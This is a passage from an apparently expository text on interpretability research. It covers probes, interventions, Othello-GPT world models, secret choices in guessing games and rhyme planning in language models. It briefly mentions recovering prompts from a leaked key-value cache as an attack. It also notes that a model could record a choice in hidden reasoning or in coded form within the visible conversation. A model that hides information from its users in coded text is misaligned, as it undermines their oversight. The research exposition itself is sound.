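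A variable can also be decodable at one site while the network computes its output from another. Suppose we give the sum network a second hidden neuron that holds u but has no connection to the output. A map can then read u perfectly from this neuron without any record, but changing the neuron has no effect on the output. The intervention therefore fails whenever the algorithm predicts a different answer. This shows that the network doesn't use this copy of u, but it might still use another copy elsewhere. To show that the network never uses u, we would have to edit all the copies together.

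Sometimes a layer stores the information needed to compute a variable but not the variable itself. For example, the language model of Geiger and colleagues stored two words but not the relation between them. The map computed the relation from the words recorded in the activations.

### Do language models keep a full record of their input?

Language models almost never merge two inputs completely, as the sum network does. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last position. A function is injective if it never gives two inputs the same result. Sutter and colleagues had proved a similar result for the activations at all positions taken together, but only for models with random weights. The new theorem also covers trained models.

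The proof treats the squared distance between the last activations of two prompts as a function of the model's weights. The usual building blocks of a transformer are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights for which it isn't zero, so random initial weights give the two prompts different activations with probability 1. Training by gradient descent doesn't change this, because a step can't map a region with volume into a set without any. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum text length and a finite number of training steps.

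They also looked for counterexamples. Among 100,000 prompts, which form about 5 billion pairs, no two had the same activations at the last position in any of the models they tested. They then took the ten prompts with the most similar activations and extended each with every possible token. This gave over 343 billion pairs per model, and none of them matched.

If we know the activations at every position in one layer, we can recover the text. The method of Nikolaou and colleagues tries candidates for the first token until the activations match, then moves on to the next token. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the small version of GPT-2 without an error, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. They mention an attack using a leaked key-value cache as a possible application. Recovering the text from the last position alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method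 to future work.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that typical language models aren't strictly invertible, because many of their components give the same result for different inputs. They are invertible only if we restrict the inputs, for example to actual texts. The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, but a computer stores each activation in a fixed number of bits. If a model accepts long enough texts, there are more possible texts than possible activations at one position, so some texts must produce the same activations there.

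Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails to find something about the input, the information is still there. But the network may not use it. Suppose we change the sum in our example to s = x1 + 1.01 x2 + 1.001 x3, and the network rounds s to the nearest whole number before checking whether it is odd. All eight inputs now have different values of s, and we can read x1, x2 and x3 from the digits. The input (0, 1, 0) gives 1.01, and (0, 0, 1) gives 1.001. We can then compute u from s alone. But the network gives the same answers as before, and changing the digits after the decimal point has no effect if s still rounds to the same whole number.

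Injectivity therefore makes it less surprising that some map can decode a variable. But we can't infer from injectivity how complicated the map has to be or whether the later layers use the information the map extracts.

### Networks that play Othello

Researchers have studied these questions in detail with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. If a new disc and another of the same colour enclose a row of the opponent's discs, the enclosed discs flip to that colour. Every move must flip at least one disc.

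In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million random Othello games. The network receives only the squares on which the players have placed discs, and learns to predict a legal next move. Its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues also tried removing from the training data every game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network can't just have memorized the games.

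A natural algorithm for this task tracks the board and works out the legal moves from it. The moves played so far determine the board, so a map that may read the move list can always compute it. The existence of such a map therefore doesn't show whether the activations contain the board in a form that the rest of the network uses.

#### Reading the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations at the latest move. The best linear probe was wrong about 20% of the time, and the best non-linear one only 1.7% of the time. On a network with random weights, both kinds were wrong at least 25% of the time.

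Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then showed that the earlier linear probes had been trained to predict the wrong variable. They trained a linear probe to predict whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. Its accuracy was up to 99.6%, compared with about 75% for black and white.

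To turn "mine" or "yours" into a colour, we need to know whose turn it is, which depends on whether the number of moves so far is odd or even. The colour is an XOR of the "mine" or "yours" label and whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't compute an XOR. If we record one bit about the past, whose turn it is, we can read the colours accurately by using one linear map for Black's turns and another for White's.

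*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured how well the board can be predicted from a record that shows which player placed a disc on each square and when, but omits all flips. A model trained on this record alone predicted 80% of the squares correctly, compared with 46% for guessing. The linear probe for black and white reached only 74% in the same test, so its score is no evidence that the network computes flips. For "mine" and "yours", the model trained on the record scored 81% and the linear probe 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the model's score and a perfect one. The network must therefore have worked out most of the flips, but this comparison doesn't test whether it uses them.

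Other networks also learn about the layout of the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game and matched their internal representations to the squares of the board without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy. This result does not cover the discs on the board.

#### Changing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT uses the board by changing its activations until their probe read a different colour on one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed.

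| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, boards that can occur in a game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, boards that can't occur in a game | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce are especially informative because, unlike in the sum network, our intervention isn't equivalent to changing the input. The predictions still changed as expected, which is good evidence that later layers work out the moves from the altered board.

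Nanda and colleagues used a much simpler edit. For each square, they took a fixed direction from their linear probe, such as the direction for "mine", and added it to the activations. Unlike our edit of the sum, this doesn't require working out a new value from the earlier inputs.

Both groups edited several layers. Li and colleagues started at a middle layer and continued to the last, because they expected later layers to use earlier information that a single edit would leave unchanged. In one example, they flipped a disc in the fifth layer and the next layer restored the old colour. When they repeated the edit in later layers, the new colour remained. The network can probably recover the old colour from the unedited information at earlier positions.

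An edit to a single layer can therefore fail even if the network uses the board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the activations to scratch paper on which several layers gradually build the board while others already use it. It also notes that editing one layer had some effect.

A successful edit doesn't identify the network's own representation exactly, either. *MetaOthello* (2026) examined networks trained on several versions of the game with different rules. A probe for one version could change the predictions in another almost as well as that version's own probe, even when the two probes were only moderately similar.

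#### Does the network work from the board?

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual account as two steps, in which the network first updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues' results complicate both steps.

A game has up to 60 moves and the network has only eight layers, so the network has to work out each board from the moves so far without going through all the earlier boards in sequence. A refinement mapping wouldn't distinguish this from an algorithm that updates the board one move at a time. If the activations map to the right board after every move, each change of the board is a legal step of the algorithm, however the network computed it.

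The network also doesn't always need the complete board to find the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end. The network might use a shortcut late in the game, since fewer squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves. But editing the network's representation of the board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors. Nanda and colleagues therefore suggest that the network uses several methods side by side.

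#### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained on Othello rely on the board when they learn something new. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 examples, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the network works from the board, it should give the same label to two move sequences that lead to the same board, but shouldn't consistently give the same label to different boards.

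On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, their transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer not trained on Othello scored 0.71 on the first measure and 0.84 on the second, so learning the game made the network worse at telling boards apart. All the networks they tested were more likely to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves.

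The network still had the information about the board, even though it looks like one that merges states. When Vafa and colleagues trained the networks to say which colour had more discs, the transformer that had learned Othello was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the one that hadn't. The network seems to contain more information about the board than it uses when it has only a few examples.

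Two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later, so a machine that carries forward only its current state has to keep them apart. A transformer can merge them at one position and still predict later moves correctly, because it can recompute the board from the earlier moves in its cache. This could explain why it distinguishes boards so poorly, but results from other networks don't clearly support the explanation. Vafa and colleagues also tested two older kinds of network that have no such cache and carry a fixed-size state from move to move. One scored 0.80 at distinguishing boards, higher than the transformer, and the other scored 0.61, slightly lower than the transformer.

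## Algorithm choices that the network has not yet made

An algorithm may make a free choice early that the network settles only later. A record of the past is not enough to recover such a choice, though it is enough to recover an Othello board. Language models can settle a choice late because they produce text by sampling. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and separate software, called the sampler, draws one. The token is added to the text, and the model computes new probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the sampler always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

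If the weights are fixed, the text so far determines the model's activations. Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that two runs with the same text are therefore in the same state, even if the sampler later picks different tokens for them. If the algorithm has already made different choices in the two runs, a refinement mapping needs a prophecy variable, as it did for the system that displays ten values.

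A model's answer also depends partly on the sampler, which is software outside the network and can pick an answer to which the model gave a lower probability. Shkolnikov showed two models a log of equipment events and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the log listed more than five warnings. In most states, the sampler's settings excluded the false answer. In the rest, about one response in five was false, even though the model sometimes gave the true answer a higher probability.

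### Twenty questions with four objects

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate late choices with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. They argue that a language model told to think of an object doesn't settle on one, but generates each answer to fit the earlier ones. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which presents a version of the game for students, compares this behavior to a "surprise version" that the physicist John Archibald Wheeler described, in which the questions help bring the object into being.

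Suppose there are only four objects: a cat, a dog, an owl and a kite. We can compare two ways of answering.

- The chooser picks an object at random before the game and answers truthfully.
- The improviser picks nothing. It looks at the objects that fit its answers so far, and says yes with a probability equal to the share of them for which "yes" is true. When we ask for the object, it draws one of those that remain.

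If we ask "Is it alive?", "Can it fly?" and "What is it?", four games are possible.

| Answers | Probability with the chooser | Probability with the improviser |
|---|---|---|
| yes, no, cat | 1/4 | 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
| yes, no, dog | 1/4 | 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
| yes, yes, owl | 1/4 | 3/4 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/4 |
| no, yes, kite | 1/4 | 1/4 × 1 × 1 = 1/4 |

The probabilities also agree for any other questions. The probability of each answer is the number of objects that remain after it, divided by the number before it. When we multiply these fractions, everything cancels except 1/4. So nobody can tell the players apart from transcripts, however many they read. If the improviser tossed a fair coin for each open question instead, the same four games would be possible, but half of all games played would end with the kite.

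The improviser is the implementation and the chooser is the specification. The improviser's state is the transcript so far, and the chooser's state is the transcript together with the object. Dropping the object maps the chooser to the improviser, but no refinement mapping exists from the improviser to the chooser. The improviser has only one state before the first question, and the mapping would have to assign an object, say the owl, to that state. The improviser may then answer that the object isn't alive, which a chooser with the owl can't do.

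There is, however, a backward simulation that relates each state of the improviser to every state of the chooser that has the same transcript and an object consistent with that transcript.

| Improviser's transcript | Objects in the related states |
|---|---|
| empty | cat, dog, owl, kite |
| alive | cat, dog, owl |
| alive, can't fly | cat, dog |
| alive, can't fly, "dog" | dog |

The relation is total because the improviser never rules out the last remaining object. It relates the empty transcript only to the chooser's start states, since the chooser may start with any of the four objects. To match a step backwards, the chooser keeps the object it has after the step, because an object that fits the longer transcript also fits the shorter one. Each improviser state is related to at most four chooser states, so the relation proves that the improviser implements the chooser.

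We could also turn the improviser into a copy of the chooser by adding a prophecy variable that predicts which object the improviser will name. But the relation and the variable depend only on the transcript, so we can't use them to determine whether a particular player picked an object in advance.

### Rewinding the game

Shanahan and colleagues describe a test that does separate the two players. Many chat programs let users regenerate the last response. Suppose the player has said that the object is alive and can't fly. We ask what the object is, then regenerate the answer repeatedly. A chooser who picked the dog says "dog" every time, while the improviser says "cat" or "dog" with equal probability each time and has only a 1 in 512 chance of giving the same answer ten times in a row.

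A single transcript can't show this difference, because the test compares several continuations of the same state. Machines L and E differ in the same way, since they have the same traces but choose at different times.

The result depends on what we restore when we rewind. If we also reset the sampler's random numbers, the improviser repeats itself. If we rewind to before the chooser picks, it may pick something else. A language model can also become a chooser. Shanahan and colleagues note that it might write the object in a monologue hidden from the user, or in coded form in the visible conversation. Regenerating the last response then doesn't remove the object, because it is already part of the text.

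### Four claims about a later output

When people say that a model has already decided what to write, they may mean any of four things, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| A probe can predict the later output from the current activations | The probe does better on new texts than guesses based on the visible text and on how common each output is |
| The current state fixes the output under greedy decoding | None is needed beyond the fact that the computation is deterministic |
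| The state and the sampler's random numbers together fix the output | The sampler draws from a reproducible list of numbers, and nobody changes the rest of the input |
| The model holds a plan that later computation uses | Changing the suspected plan changes later words as predicted, while comparable random changes don't |

A probe can correctly predict the network's answer even if the network has not yet planned one. If the improviser has said that the object is alive and can fly, anyone who has read the transcript knows it will name the owl. If a model names the number 7 in most games, a probe that always predicts 7 will usually be right. But when two games have the same transcript so far, no probe can tell which will end with the cat and which with the dog.

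Under greedy decoding, every output looks as if it was decided early. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, prove that if we stop a greedy run at any point and continue greedily, we get the rest of the same run. The final answer is therefore the same wherever we stop, even if the model has not yet computed it. Similarly, when a program that prints the digits of π starts, its millionth digit is already determined, although none of its variables holds that digit yet.

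Including the random numbers extends this to ordinary sampling. Suppose the improviser draws a number between 0 and 1 for each question and says yes if the number is below the required probability. If the numbers are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, it says that the object is alive, because 0.6 is less than 3/4, and that it can't fly, because 0.5 is more than 1/3. The last number selects the cat from the two remaining animals. So the random numbers fix the object, but only for these questions. If we start with "Does it purr?", the answer is no, because 0.6 is more than 1/4, and the improviser can no longer name the cat. The chooser would have kept the same object whatever we asked. We can therefore test for a fixed object, even at temperature 0, by going back and asking different questions.

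Only the last claim in the table is about how the model works. To test it, researchers intervene on the activations, as they do in interchange interventions, and check whether this changes words much later in the text.

### Secret choices

The improviser would get a perfect score on some existing tests. In the twenty-questions game of *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), for example, the model loses if it contradicts its earlier answers, but nobody checks whether it had chosen a word at the start.

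In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked the model for its secret at several points in a guessing game, each time in a separate branch so that the question didn't affect the main game. They took the model's probabilities for ten options as its implicit belief and measured how often the final choice differed from the initial one. In most cases they used temperature 0 so that random draws wouldn't cause inconsistencies. They found that the choice drifted during the game.

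Shkolnikov objects that the model may not have made a choice that could drift, because the question adds tokens to the text and the answer reflects the state after those tokens. To test this, Shkolnikov showed ten numbered options to two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Shkolnikov later asked which they had chosen.

| What the text contained before the question | The models' later answers |
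|---|---|
| only the instruction to choose secretly | spread over the ten options |
| a statement that the secret choice was option 8 | option 8, with a probability of about 99.9% |
| an option that the sampler had drawn | that option, in about 99% of branches |

The experimenter's software wrote "DONE" and the answers to the questions in between, so all games with the same instructions had the same transcript. This alone means the models couldn't have made a different secret choice in each game. They might still have favoured the same option every time, but the spread of their answers is evidence against this. In Luo and colleagues' study, answers to repeated questions drifted in a similar way when the text contained no choice, and almost never drifted when it did. Both studies suggest that models don't behave as if they have made a choice unless someone writes it down. Their interpretations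 differ on whether the model's belief changed or never existed.

#### Hangman

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested a larger game in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. The model thinks of a word and shows the positions of the letters the player guesses correctly. After four turns, the researchers split the conversation into branches. In one, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked about five candidates, including the revealed word, all of which fit the letters so far. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed word and rejected the other four. Each model played 50 games under each condition.

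| What the model could keep between turns | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only the public conversation | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| all its hidden reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| a short private note, rewritten each turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

An improviser would also do badly. If five equally likely words remain and it confirms each with probability 1/5, it passes in 1/5 × (4/5)⁴, or about 8%, of games. If more words remain, it passes less often. The models without private memory scored in the same range, but their failures were somewhat different. GPT-OSS 20B typically rejected every candidate, while the 120B version often confirmed words just because they were plausible.

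Standard chat software discards a model's hidden reasoning after each turn, so a model may pick a word and lose it before the next guess. Four existing memory systems didn't solve this problem because they mainly store and retrieve what is already in the conversation. With a private note, the model can write the word down and reread it later, much as Shanahan and colleagues had suggested. The note was less reliable in a game where the model played a patient with a hidden illness. Qwen3 32B scored only 18% in that game with the note and tended to give the illness away.

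Baldelli and colleagues also present a theorem that an agent limited to the public conversation can't both leave the word open and answer consistently with a fixed word. This is too strong as stated. A model that uses "jazz" in every game always answers consistently without memory between turns, and the player can't identify the word until enough letters are visible. The model could also vary the word by computing it from the player's opening message. The argument does show that such an agent can't keep different secrets in two games with the same transcript.

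### A verdict that settles before it appears

Zhang and colleagues propose a way to measure when a model's answer becomes stable, without relying on greedy continuations. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct whether the sum of four numbers was even and told it to end a five-line reply with "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". Before each token, they computed

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no),

where P is the probability that the model would continue directly with that verdict. They count the answer as settled once δ favours the eventual verdict with an absolute value of at least 2, provided that δ doesn't switch sides before the verdict appears. A value of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 88% for the favoured answer, if we consider only these two answers.

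On average, the answer settled 17 tokens before the verdict became visible. Three variants with different wording, answer words or arithmetic averaged between 17 and 31 tokens. The measure tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct. In one variant, for example, eight wrong answers settled early.

A linear probe recovered δ from the activations with a correlation of about 0.95 in the main task. This supports the claim that the output is predictable, but the evidence that the model uses this information is weak. When Zhang and colleagues changed the activations to shift δ, the shifts were small and didn't reliably change the verdict.

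The model also has no free choice in this task, because the numbers in the question determine whether their sum is even. A map to the right answer therefore needs only a record of the input. In a rhyming poem, by contrast, several words may fit.

### Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A model can write a rhyming line by improvising until it reaches the end and then looking for a word that rhymes, or by choosing the last word in advance and writing towards it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

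To see how the model produced "rabbit", researchers used a second network that imitates parts of the model with 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They then traced which features contributed to the word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline token, before the model wrote any of the second line.

They tested these features by intervening in the original model.

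- When they suppressed "rabbit", the words in the middle of the line changed to ones that lead to "habit".
- When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", the last word changed, but only if they intervened at the newline.
- In a random sample of 25 other poems, they added a feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with that word in 70% of cases.

This is good evidence that later computation uses the features. It also shows that they represent more than the rhyming sound. For example, after a line ending in "light", the model with the added feature wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme.

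However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. Even in the carrot poem, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active, so they didn't represent a single choice. If sampling can still lead to either word, the state at the newline doesn't determine which one the model will write. We then need a prophecy variable to map the model to an algorithm that picks one word before writing the line. We don't need one for an algorithm that keeps a weighted list of candidates and narrows it down as it writes. A model can therefore plan ahead without having made the choice that a simpler algorithm would already have made.

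### Looking for the plan in open models

*What's the plan?* (2026) describes the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku as a small number of persuasive examples from one closed model. The paper uses a simpler method, which adds a fixed vector to the activations and doesn't require millions of features. Across a range of open models, this method could change the rhyme of a line or the answer to a question.

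Probe results also point to the end of the preceding line. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes predicted the coming rhyme much better at that line's last word and at the newline than at later positions. Tests on smaller Qwen, Gemma and Llama models suggest that the signal at the newline emerges as models get larger. But the last word of the line already determines the sound the next line must rhyme with, so a probe can predict the rhyme from a record of the past, whether or not the model has planned a particular word.

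Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, changed the features in Qwen3 models for the rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line. In models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the second line then ended in the new rhyme, and the earlier words in that line changed too. They call the effect on the last word forward planning. Backward planning means that the model also chooses the earlier words so that they lead to the rhyme. To test this, they gave the words that had preceded the new rhyme to the same model without the intervention. It still returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases. This figure is somewhat inflated because they only used examples in which the model had originally rhymed successfully. They conclude that there is no strong backward planning in these models.

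#### Improvisation in smaller models

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the newline effect in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six sets of features. In some tests, where the prompt stopped just before the rhyming word, changing features at the end of the prompt, or in one case a token earlier, affected that word, but changing them at the newline did not. The probability of the injected word rose to 0.48 and 0.85 in the two strongest of seven combinations of model and features, but stayed below 0.01 in the others. Random features also had their greatest effect on the output at the end of the prompt, although it was much weaker, so the position of the effect alone is not evidence of a plan.

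These prompts left the model almost nothing to plan, so Jacopin also ended them at the newline and let the models write the whole last line. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a feature for "around" at the newline made "around" the first word of 703 out of 720 lines. But the rhyme usually stayed the same, as in "Around the beach he soon found out." The number of lines ending in the rhyme of "around" rose only from 21 to 38, and the difference was no longer significant after removing lines that ended in "around" itself.

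A failure like this could mean the features were the wrong ones. Jacopin therefore ran a further test without features, on Gemma 2 2B alone. It used pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme for the fourth. The test replaced one poem's activations at the newline with the other's in every layer. If the newline held the plan, the fourth line should have switched to the other poem's rhyme. It did so in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. This difference could be due to chance, and the test could have detected a rate of 1.4%.

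This is strong evidence that Gemma 2 2B doesn't keep its rhyme at the newline, but it doesn't rule out a plan elsewhere. The replacement left the last word of the third line in place, so the model could still read that word's activations from its cache while writing the fourth line. It could have found the rhyme there when it needed it, or formed a plan there in advance.

Jacopin considers three explanations:

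- the models are too small to plan,
- they have a plan in a form that the features don't capture, or
- they improvise and choose the rhyme when they reach it.

The replacement test makes a hidden plan at the newline unlikely. The idea that planning requires a larger model fits the results for Claude 3.5 Haiku and the larger Qwen3 models, but Jacopin's experiments can't test it. The effect at the end of the prompt was stronger in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model than in the 1.7-billion one. Improvisation is the simplest account of the small models, but the evidence for it is the failure to find a plan. Jacopin therefore reports the plan at the newline as "not recovered" rather than refuted.

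Rhymes are also an unusually convenient test. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports a search for other subjects where a plan could be located the same way, including computer code and cooking. Of these subjects, only rhymes had distinct clusters of features in the models it examined. The models may still plan what they write about the others, but a method that relies on such clusters can't show whether they do.
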